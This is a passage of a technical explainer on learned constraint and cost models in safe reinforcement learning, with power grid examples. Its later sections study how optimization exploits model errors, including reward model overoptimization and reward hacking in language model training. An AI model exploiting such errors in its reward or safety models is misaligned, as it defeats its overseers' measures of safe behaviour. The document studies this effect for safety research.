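# Learned cost models in place of equation-defined constraints in safe reinforcement learning

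## Constraints written as equations and constraints learned from data

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to earn reward while keeping within limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) to increase the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, such as keeping a robot arm from hitting a person or a power line from overheating. Engineers can write some of these constraints as formulas. Where no usable formula exists, or where computing it takes too long, they use a model fitted to data instead. Such a model makes mistakes, and an agent trained against it may settle on actions that the model wrongly predicts are within the limits. Researchers know this problem from learned models of reward. Power grids are a good setting for studying it in learned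 models of constraints, because engineers can usually compute the real limit afterwards and count how often the agent broke it.

### From a voltage limit to a cost

Grid engineers express voltage "per unit" (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so that 1.0 p.u. is exactly on target. In a local network with many rooftop solar panels the voltage can sag at night, when loads are heavy, and climb in the middle of the day, when the panels produce most. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, work with the usual allowance of 5% either way. At every bus $i$ (a bus is a node of the network, where lines, loads or generators connect) the voltage $v_i$ must satisfy

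$$0.95 \le v_i \le 1.05 .$$

A learning algorithm needs a number at each time step rather than an inequality. The simplest translation is a cost of 1 if any bus is outside the band and 0 otherwise. Qu and his co-authors assign one agent to each solar inverter, which connects the panels to the grid and can raise or lower the local voltage. The agents learn to keep both this cost and electrical losses low.

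The general form of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. A plain Markov decision process consists of states $s$, actions $a$, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward $R$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard constrained version, which adds cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

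$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d_i .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives earlier time steps more weight than later ones, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that may occur under the policy.

Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy that keeps the voltage perfect on most days and lets it collapse on a few can still meet it. In lecture slides on constrained reinforcement learning, Poupart (2025) sorts constraints by whether they apply at each instant or to a running total, and by whether they must hold with certainty, with high probability or only on average. The constrained Markov decision process limits the running total on average. In *Make Safe Decisions in Power System*,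 Bi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider this too weak for grid emergencies, where a single brief violation can be catastrophic, and require the cost to stay under its limit at every step.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Many algorithms handle the constraint by turning it into a penalty whose size changes during training. With one cost, they work on the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

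where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. The policy changes so as to raise $L$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed, which amounts to subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. Then the multiplier moves in proportion to the breach,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. It rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens it to a price on violations that the algorithm learns. Cruder rules exist too. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, double the multiplier after any training iteration with a violation and halve it otherwise.

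A known weakness of the update is that it accumulates past violations, so the multiplier may be far too high by the time the policy complies. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and violations return. *CSPO* (2026) describes a remedy from control engineering, which adds one term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast it is changing. These terms damp the swings but add more settings to tune.

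Some violations remain even when the safety cost is calculated from physical equations. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of five grid-operation tasks with hand-written safety costs. In one task, an agent commits and dispatches 54 generators on a standard test network of 118 buses. Trained on operating cost alone, the agent spent £1.58 million a day, with a line overload rate of 36% and a reserve shortfall rate of 7%. Adding an adaptive multiplier for each type of violation eliminated the shortfalls and cut the overload rate to 6%, but raised the operating cost to £3.50 million a day. In a stress test with line ratings cut to 85%, the constrained agent's overload rate rose to 16%. The safety costs came from a grid calculation at every step, so errors in a learned cost function cannot explain the remaining violations. A violation rate under a learned constraint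 is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to the rate under a calculated one.

### The limits on a power grid

The basic calculation is power flow. Given the demand at each bus and the settings of the generators, it finds the voltages and the flows on the lines that result. For active power, the part that does useful work, the equation at bus $i$ is

$$p_i = v_i^2\sum_j g_{ij}-v_i\sum_j v_j\,\big(g_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+b_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\big),$$

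where $p_i$ is the power entering the network at that bus, the sums run over neighbouring buses $j$, $g_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are electrical properties of the connecting line, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in phase angle between the two voltages. A similar equation covers reactive power, which shuttles back and forth without doing net work but strongly affects voltage. The equations are nonlinear, so computers solve them by successive correction. *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening* (2026) puts the usual number of iterations at fewer than ten.

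An operator can use the solution to check whether each voltage lies within its band and whether each line carries less than its thermal rating, the flow above which it overheats. Optimal power flow is the harder problem of choosing the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost within these limits. *LUMINA* (2026) notes that standard methods solve the power flow equations efficiently, whereas optimal power flow with the full alternating-current equations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

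Operators therefore often use a linear simplification called DC optimal power flow. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) explains that, despite its name, the method does not involve direct current. It sets every voltage to 1 p.u., sets the conductances $g_{ij}$ to zero and replaces the sine of each angle difference with the difference itself. A model that fixes all voltages at 1 cannot detect a voltage violation. The 118-bus task in Pan and colleagues' benchmark uses this simplification. Even a constraint written as an equation may thus be an approximation, so "true constraint" means the limit that must hold in the real system or in the simulator that researchers have agreed to trust.

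N-1 security, the requirement that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any one component, makes the problem much larger. *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Murzakhanov, Venzke and colleagues, 2020) formulates this requirement for line outages. The generator settings stay fixed when a line fails, and every voltage, flow and balance condition must hold again for each listed outage. The problem therefore has one set of constraints for the intact grid and another for each outage.

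The other requirement is dynamic stability. Power flow describes a grid at rest, but a disturbance sets it moving, and the movement has to die out. For small disturbances, engineers linearize the equations of motion around the operating point and compute the eigenvalues $\mu$ of the resulting matrix, each of which corresponds to one pattern of oscillation. The damping ratio

$$\zeta=\frac{-\operatorname{Re}\mu}{\sqrt{(\operatorname{Re}\mu)^2+(\operatorname{Im}\mu)^2}}$$

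measures how quickly that oscillation fades, and a negative value means that it grows. The grid is small-signal stable, with some reserve, if the lowest damping ratio exceeds a chosen minimum such as 3%. For large disturbances such as short circuits, linearizing is not enough and engineers simulate the differential equations. The recovery standard that Vu and colleagues use is of this type: after the fault clears, the voltage must be back to at least 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds.

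### When a model has to stand in

The voltage band is one of the constraints that a computer can evaluate quickly from an equation, so there is little reason to learn it from data. Pan and colleagues rewrote the grid calculations to run on a graphics processor, and their 118-bus task then ran at about 54,000 steps per second across 4,096 parallel copies, with an optimal power flow in every step.

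Other constraints can be computed from an equation or a simulation, but too slowly to use inside optimization. According to Murzakhanov and colleagues, requiring small-signal stability under every listed outage makes optimal power flow intractable. Computing all the answers in advance is not practical either. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (Thams, Venzke and colleagues, 2018) counts the operating points that a brute-force survey would need. For a test grid of 14 buses and five generators, with outputs in steps of one megawatt, a single pattern of demand gives about 2.5 million points. A grid of 162 buses gives $7\times10^{29}$, which would take more than $10^{16}$ years to check at a million points a second.

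Speed also matters during operation. Bi and colleagues studied load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to stop a voltage collapse. Testing combinations of cuts in steps of 20% took more than 100 seconds, while their trained networks produced an answer in 1.33 milliseconds.

The search is slow, but Murzakhanov and colleagues point out that checking whether the dynamic constraints hold for one fixed state of the system remains efficient. Grid researchers can therefore count false-safe errors, in which the learned constraint accepts a point that the true constraint rejects. To find them, they can let an optimizer use the learned constraint and then run the full calculation only on the solution the optimizer returns.

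Bi and colleagues' stability estimator exceeded 95% accuracy on test data. They then ran 100 scenarios that the agent had not seen in training and checked the outcomes by simulation. The agent caused 26 violations alone and 6 when the estimator corrected its actions. They attribute the remaining 6 to very rare cases that the estimator had failed to capture. The scenarios deliberately included the edges of the operating range, which made them harder than ordinary test data, so these 6 violations alone are not enough to conclude that optimization steered the agent toward the estimator's errors.

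Some constraints have no equation. For example, whether a chatbot's answer would help someone hurt another person is a matter of judgement. People can label examples, but nobody can write the function that produces the labels, and no simulator can provide the right answer. A later check means asking more people, who may disagree with the first group. False-safe errors are still possible in principle, but to count them, someone has to decide whose judgement is the true constraint.

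### Cost functions, safety critics and classifiers

A learned constraint is any model fitted to data that predicts whether, or by how much, the true constraint is violated. It comes in three main forms.

| Form | Input | Output | Training labels | Place in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost function | A state and an action | The cost of this one step, or the distance to the limit | Costs from a simulator or measurements, or human ratings | Replaces the written cost, steers the multiplier, or corrects proposed actions |
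| Safety critic | A state and an action | Expected future cost, or the probability of failure | Observed cost plus the critic's own estimate for the next step | Enters the policy update as the quantity to keep low |
| Feasibility classifier | A grid operating point | Secure or insecure | The result of a full security check at sampled points | Replaces the security constraints inside an optimizer |

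The system of Qu and colleagues contains two of them. Its one-step cost estimator $\hat C(s,a)$ learns by squared error to reproduce the cost $c_t$ that the simulator recorded, and the multiplier rises when this estimate exceeds the limit. Its safety critic $Q^c(s,a)$ looks further ahead. The critic's training target is

$$y^c=c_t+\gamma\,\bar Q^c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar Q^c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic itself. Only the first term comes from the simulator. The rest is the critic's own opinion about the next step, so an error there can feed into later targets. The policy then learns to raise the estimated future reward minus $\lambda Q^c$. Qu and colleagues added the one-step estimator because they did not trust the critic to set the multiplier, and when they removed the estimator, voltage control improved for a while in training and then deteriorated.

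Cost functions can also be used in a conventional optimizer without an agent. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025), a neural network uses a power grid's generation and demand to predict the lowest frequency each bus will reach after an outage. The optimizer uses that prediction in place of the differential equations. Bi and colleagues' estimator predicts the distance to the boundary of stability, and their method adjusts each proposed action along the gradient of that prediction until the predicted distance is large enough. This resembles a safety layer, which moves an action to the nearest one predicted to be safe.

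A feasibility classifier predicts whether an operating point violates the constraints, but not by how much. Murzakhanov and colleagues' network takes generator power outputs and voltage settings as input and returns two numbers. It classifies the point as secure if the first number is at least as large as the second. The labels come from sampling settings and testing each against all the limits, outages and stability conditions.

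The choice of sample points strongly affects such a classifier. Historical records contain few insecure states, because operators avoid them, and uniform sampling mostly produces points far from the boundary between secure and insecure states. Of the 2.5 million points in the 14-bus example, Thams and colleagues found only 1,457 (0.06%) with a damping ratio within a quarter of a percentage point of the 3% limit. A classifier can score well on randomly drawn test points even if its training data included almost no points near the boundary.

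### Choices inside a hand-written cost

Writing the cost by hand does not settle what the agent will learn. Qu and colleagues compared three costs for the same voltage band. The Boolean cost is the one described above: 0 if all buses comply, 1 otherwise. The step cost is 0 if all comply, 0.5 if at least 90% but not all do, and 1 below that. The voltage-deviation cost is the mean distance from the nominal value,

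$$C(s,a)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}|v_i-1.0| ,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of buses.

The Boolean, step and deviation costs each discard information. Under the Boolean cost, an action that brings twenty buses back into the band but leaves one outside scores no better than doing nothing. Under the step cost, one bus out of range in a 141-bus network has the same cost as fourteen. The deviation cost can even be higher for a safe state than for an unsafe one. In a network of 100 buses, if all of them sit at 1.04 p.u., none violates the limit and the cost is 0.04. If 99 sit at exactly 1.0 and one at 1.10, that one is well outside the band, yet the cost is 0.001.

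The researchers tested the costs on simulated networks of 33, 141 and 322 buses and measured the share of time steps in which every bus stayed in range. With the Boolean cost, the agents reached 100% on the smallest network but failed on the two larger ones. The step cost did best overall. The deviation cost did poorly on 141 buses but came close to the step cost on 322, where full compliance was rare and a graded signal presumably helped more than a sharp boundary. This last comparison is the least certain because results on the largest network varied considerably between runs. Still, the physics and the limit were the same throughout, and only the method of expressing the limit as a numerical cost changed. A neural network trained to predict the deviation cost would reproduce that cost's wrong ranking even if its predictions were perfect.

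The limit $d$ is also a choice. Qu and colleagues rescale their costs to run from −1 to 1 and set the limit at −0.5. If that rescaling is linear, the limit corresponds to 0.25 on the original scale. With the Boolean cost, the multiplier would then start to rise only when the estimated rate of violation passed one time step in four. The trained agents had far fewer violations than this on the smaller networks, but the formal constraint did not require that.

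When a grid has several kinds of limit, the designer must also decide whether to combine them into one cost. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) combines all operating limits into one cost with one multiplier, whereas Pan and colleagues record and penalize line overloads and reserve shortfalls separately. A single cost makes training simpler, but it lets a policy offset more voltage violations with fewer line overloads, as long as the total stays under the limit.

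## Why optimization finds the errors of a learned constraint

A learned constraint can classify almost every point in a test set correctly and still misclassify the point an optimizer returns. Test points are a random sample, but an optimizer searches the accepted points for the one with the highest reward or the lowest cost, and points accepted by mistake are often among the best by that measure.

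### How the error enters the objective

Write the learned cost as the true cost plus an error,

$$\hat C(x)=C(x)+e(x),$$

where $x$ is whatever the optimizer chooses, such as an action or a set of generator outputs. The true constraint is $C(x)\le d$. The optimizer enforces $\hat C(x)\le d$ instead, which is the same as

$$C(x)\le d-e(x).$$

Each point therefore has its own effective limit. A positive error makes the limit stricter than intended, so the optimizer may give up reward unnecessarily, while a negative error loosens it and can allow a point that violates the true constraint.

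A constraint is binding if the optimizer could earn more by violating it. Its Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is then positive and measures how much more reward would become available if the limit rose by one unit. An error of −0.1 at some point acts like raising the limit there by 0.1, which is worth about $0.1\lambda$. The penalized training objective contains the same bonus:

$$R(x)-\lambda\big(\hat C(x)-d\big)=R(x)-\lambda\big(C(x)-d\big)-\lambda e(x).$$

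Between two points with equal reward and equal true cost, the optimizer picks the one whose cost the model underestimates more. If the constraint does not bind, its multiplier $\lambda$ is zero and the error does not affect the choice. For example, if a grid's cheapest dispatch already keeps every voltage within its band, a poor voltage model does no harm as long as it also predicts voltages within the band for that dispatch.

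This effect is closely related to the winner's curse in economics, where the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the name "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler (2006) and notes that the effect can arise even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes the effect in conventional optimizers that use learned constraints, which frequently return solutions that violate the true constraint.

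### One percent of accepted points

Suppose that 1% of the points a learned constraint accepts are false-safe, and that every false-safe point is cheaper than every truly safe one. The optimizer draws $n$ accepted points at random and keeps the cheapest. It returns a truly safe point only if all $n$ draws are truly safe, so the chance of a violation is

$$1-0.99^{\,n}.$$

With one draw, the chance is 1%, the same as on ordinary test data. Searching over 100 draws raises it to 63%, although the model and its test error are unchanged.

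The result depends heavily on the assumption about cost, so the table compares that assumption with two others. In the middle column, half of the false-safe points have a lower cost than every truly safe point, and the other half have a higher cost. In the last column, cost is unrelated to whether a point is false-safe.

| Draws | All false-safe points cheaper | Half cheaper, half more expensive | Cost unrelated |
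|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1% |

If even a small group of false-safe points has lower costs than every truly safe point, an optimizer that draws enough points will select one of them. If both kinds of point occur all the way down to the lowest costs, the chance of selecting a false-safe point levels off as the optimizer draws more. For example, suppose the ratio of false-safe to truly safe points is 1 to 99 overall but 10 to 99 among the lowest-cost points. The chance of a violation then approaches 10/109, or about 9%.

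Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study a process close to the one in the last column. A language model writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests, and nothing ranks the programs that pass. Some wrong programs also pass, and more attempts cannot make these false positives less likely, so accuracy cannot rise past a fixed ceiling. Without a ranking by cost, extra search does not reduce the errors, but it does not select for them either.

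Grid dispatch is probably nearer the first two columns, because security costs money. If the cheapest dispatch were also secure, the security constraint would not bind. Very cheap points may be so far from secure that any reasonable classifier rejects them, so the insecure points it wrongly accepts are likely to cost slightly less than the best secure dispatch. A real optimizer does not draw points at random, so $n$ only roughly measures its effort. An exact solver finds the cheapest accepted point, as if $n$ were unlimited.

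Test accuracy also differs from the share of accepted points that are false-safe. Suppose a classifier has 99% accuracy, as did one that grid researchers tested inside a dispatch optimizer. If it accepts 5% of the test points and half of its errors are false-safe, the false-safe points make up 0.5% of all points but 10% of the accepted ones.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that accuracy on random points does not bound the violation rate of optimized ones. Their example uses points $(u,v)$ in a unit square. The true constraint is $u+v\le 1$, but the learned constraint ignores $u$ and requires only $v\le 1$. Split conformal prediction, a standard correction, tightens the learned constraint to $v\le 1-q$, where the margin $q$ is chosen from held-out data to cover the model's error at, say, 90% of random points.

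Every objective in the example favours a high $v$, so the solver always goes to the upper edge, $v=1-q$. Depending on the objective, it then goes to either the left corner, $u=0$, where the true constraint holds, or the right corner, $u=1$, where the true constraint fails. The violation rate is the share of objectives that favour the right corner, which can range from 0 to 100%. Raising the coverage on random points from 90% to 99% does not change this rate.

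### Boundaries, missing data and time

An optimizer can reach errors in a learned constraint by pushing solutions up to the learned boundary, by moving outside the region covered by the training data, or by accumulating small errors over many time steps.

When the learned constraint binds, the solution lies where $\hat C(x)=d$, so its true cost is $d-e(x)$ and any negative error, however small, is a violation. If negative and positive errors are equally common on this boundary, an optimizer that landed on it at random would violate the true constraint about half the time. Improving the model makes these violations smaller but not necessarily rarer.

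Thind and his co-authors measured this in three simulated engineering problems: a reactor that produces benzene from methane, the Williams–Otto chemical plant, and Hanoi's water network. Without a margin, 49%, 37% and 51% of the returned decisions violated the true constraint. Adding a margin that covered the model's error at 89% to 94% of random inputs lowered these rates only slightly, to 48%, 35% and 48%.

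These rates are near or below one half, so boundary errors alone might explain them. Thind and colleagues therefore ran a second study on the reactor and the chemical plant, comparing the returned decisions with random points equally close to the boundary. Across 30 runs, the margin covered at least 89.5% of random inputs, but coverage at the returned decisions fell as low as 17%. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the returned decisions than at the comparison points, so the optimizer was selecting the places along the boundary where the model was most wrong. When they added a penalty that pulled the solver towards a point well inside the safe region, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

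Thind and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a random test point has zero probability of landing exactly on the learned boundary, where the optimizer's solutions lie. Reweighting random test points therefore cannot reproduce the distribution of those solutions.

Outside the region covered by its training data, the model extrapolates, and the optimizer's chosen point can violate the true constraint by a large amount. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) gives a synthetic example with unevenly distributed training data. An optimizer that used a single constraint model fitted to a large dataset returned a highly infeasible point. A method that fitted local models and stayed near the data found a point with almost no violation of the true constraint.

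Optimization can find a model's errors even within the range of the data, if the region where the model is wrong is small enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with randomly assigned treatments and a model that is accurate on average, stable and calibrated. The model is badly wrong over a narrow range of treatments, which adds little to its average error, and the optimizer picks a treatment from that range. The predicted result is about as good as the best possible, but the true result is zero.

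Errors can also accumulate over time. If a learned cost function is too low by $\eta$ at every step, it understates the discounted total by

$$\eta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $100\eta$ when $\gamma=0.99$. Random errors would partly cancel along a fixed sequence of actions, but a policy trained against the model drifts towards actions whose errors are negative, and those do not cancel. In a safety critic, an underestimate at one state also spreads to the states that lead to it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated long-run cost as a key cause of violations during training, which can occur even where a safe optimal policy exists.

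### Overoptimization of reward models

Researchers have studied the same selection effect in most detail with reward models. To train a chatbot, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then optimize the chatbot against the reward model's score. Measuring how much this optimization harms the answers would require many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels.

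They optimized against the proxies in two ways: by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and later fell, although the proxy score remained high. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With $D$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

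$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=D\,(\alpha-\beta D),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=D\,(\alpha-\beta\log D),$$

where each method has its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $D=\alpha/2\beta$ and declines from there. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and then checked it with up to 60,000, so the fit was a genuine prediction. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced overoptimization.

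Two mechanisms help explain the curves. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, that is, answers outside the data support. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

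Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-$n$ and a class of similar methods, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. A decline is therefore common but not guaranteed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a pessimistic penalty for unfamiliar answers. With this penalty, performance kept improving as the number of samples grew, while performance under ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell. This result supports Gao and colleagues' explanation of the decline.

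Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the role of data, which the 2022 formulas left open. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization cannot add to the achievable gain and risks overoptimizing. Because the square root of a logarithm grows so slowly, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this expression by only about 40% when data is the limiting factor.

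Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, their predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for this proxy favours logarithmic growth but doesn't establish its exact form. The gold scores again came from a model, and the paper leaves tests with human preferences to future work.

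*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which strong optimization of a fixed, misspecified objective provably leads to catastrophe, not just a gradual decline. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. In the paper's model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

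### How a constraint differs from a reward

An optimizer can always gain by raising a reward model's score, but it only has to keep a learned cost below a threshold. Once the predicted cost is below that threshold, the Lagrange multiplier falls, which reduces the pressure to lower the cost further. If a modest underestimate is enough to satisfy the constraint, the optimizer is not pushed to find the most extreme one.

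Some researchers have used this property to limit reward overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and tests a method called Constrained PPO, which holds the reward model's score at a target level during training instead of maximizing it. The remaining objective is to stay close to the original policy. In safe reinforcement learning, the remaining objective is the task reward, which pushes the policy towards violation when the constraint binds. The threshold limits how large an error the optimizer needs, but the optimizer keeps searching among accepted points for more reward.

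The multiplier itself may also depend on the faulty model. Safe RLHF, which trains language models with a learned cost of harm, follows this pattern: as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the constraint applies to the average learned cost. If training settles where the learned constraint is exactly met, the true cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)-d=-\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

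The policy exceeds the true limit by exactly as much as the model underestimates the policy's total cost. The multiplier cannot correct this because it responds only to the predicted cost. A multiplier driven by costs measured in a trusted simulator would keep rising until the true average cost fell to the limit.

Ordinary noise is also more harmful in a constraint than in a reward. Under Gao and colleagues' noise model, a noisy reward still leads to improvement, only less than predicted. For a constraint, a slight shortfall at the boundary is already a violation. Suppose that among the points that the reward favours, true costs are normally distributed around 2 units above the limit with a standard deviation of 2, and the model adds unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 1. Applying their formula to a point with a predicted cost exactly at the limit gives

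$$\mathbb E[C\mid\hat C=d]=(d+2)-2\cdot\frac{4}{4+1}=d+0.4 .$$

About two thirds of such points violate the true constraint, even though the model is unbiased on average. The prediction is too optimistic because the points that receive it look unusually safe for a mostly unsafe group. In a mostly safe group, the same prediction would be too pessimistic.

False alarms are harder to correct than false-safe errors. If the model wrongly rejects a point, the policy stays away and collects no data that could correct the error. The policy does visit false-safe points, so measuring the true constraint there and retraining the model can correct those errors. Regular retraining may therefore remove false-safe errors but leave false alarms, which make the policy more cautious than necessary. Without retraining, the false-safe errors also remain for the optimizer to find. Reward models have a similar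 problem with answers that they underrate, but a hard constraint excludes wrongly rejected points completely.

### The exploitability theorem

These arguments show how optimization can find errors. A 2026 theorem shows that an imperfect model almost always misranks some pair of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Let $T$ be the true transition model, $T'$ the learned one, and $J_T(\pi)$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $T$. The two models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the permitted set with

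$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

This definition requires only that two policies exist, one better in reality and the other better in the learned model. It does not require that training finds them or that they differ by much, so it is a weaker condition than exploitation measured by an increased rate of true violations.

The definition follows *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares two reward functions instead of two transition models. The paper shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, only very restrictive conditions guarantee that optimizing one reward never reduces the other.

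The world-model theorem covers every policy set with an open subset, meaning that the set contains some policy and every policy that differs from it only slightly in its action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds for the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), and also if the designer allows only policies close to optimal or close to deterministic.

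The proof uses the direction in which a small change to the policy improves its value. If this direction differs between the two models, some small step improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, and the policies before and after that step are the pair. If the direction is the same for both models throughout an open region, the algebraic form of the value function makes it the same everywhere, so the models rank all policies identically.

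Skalse and colleagues showed that, with an extra condition that the 2026 work adds, any finite set of policies allows a second reward function that differs meaningfully from the first but never reverses its rankings. The same conditions do not guarantee this for transition models. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, another never does, and the third falls in between. Every transition model ranks the policies in this order, so no learned model could mislead the agent. The guarantee still fails, because it requires a second model that differs meaningfully from the first. Whether simple conditions would restore the guarantee remains an open question.

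The paper also derives a condition under which reversals stay small. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance over all states and actions. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to $\varepsilon$ in total reward, planning is safe whenever the effective horizon $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

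$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires $\delta=0.0001$, a model 100 times as accurate. A simpler sufficient rule is to keep $h$ below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

All these results assume finitely many states and actions and the same reward under both models. The safe horizon also depends on the largest error over all state-action pairs, which an average over test data does not measure.

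### Applying the theorem to a learned cost

If the dynamics are known and only the cost is learned, the two reward functions being compared are the negatives of the true cost and the learned cost. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recovers the result of Skalse and colleagues for such pairs. A large policy set will therefore contain two policies that the true and learned costs rank in opposite order, apart from the same exceptions. The result also applies to the penalized objectives $R-\lambda C$ and $R-\lambda\hat C$ for any fixed positive $\lambda$, but it does not directly describe training in which $\lambda$ changes.

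The theorem concerns only how the learned cost ranks policies, but a constraint also depends on the level of the cost. If the learned cost is too high at every state and action by varying amounts, it may rank many policies wrongly, but every policy that satisfies the learned constraint also satisfies the true one. If it is too low by the same constant everywhere, it ranks all policies correctly and counts as unexploitable under the definition, yet some policies that satisfy the learned constraint exceed the true limit.

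The calculation behind the safe horizon is more useful for constraints because it does concern levels. Suppose that the cost function is exact, with values between 0 and 1, and only the transition model is learned. The predicted total cost of any policy then differs from the true total by at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If the optimizer must keep the predicted cost below $d-B$, every policy it accepts has a true cost within the limit, however hard it searches. With $\delta=0.01$ and an effective horizon $h$ of 10 steps, the necessary margin $B$ is 0.83 out of a maximum total cost of 10. At 100 steps it is about 50 out of 100, which would rule out most useful policies. If the cost function is also wrong by up to $\eta$ per step, the margin grows by $\eta h$.

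## A learned security classifier inside a dispatch optimizer

In 2020, Murzakhanov and colleagues replaced the security constraints in a power grid optimizer with a feasibility classifier. The optimizer looks for the cheapest dispatch, or set of generator outputs. The researchers then ran the full security calculation on every dispatch the optimizer returned, so their results include both the classifier's error on ordinary test points and the rate of true violations after optimization.

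### The grid, the data and the network

The test grid has 14 buses, five generators, 11 loads and 20 lines. A dispatch counts as secure if it meets all operating limits and a minimum damping ratio of 3%, both with every line in service and after each of 18 line outages. Murzakhanov and colleagues left out two outages because including them would have made the problem impossible to solve. For the same reason, they raised the line limits by 30% and the generators' reactive power limits by 25%.

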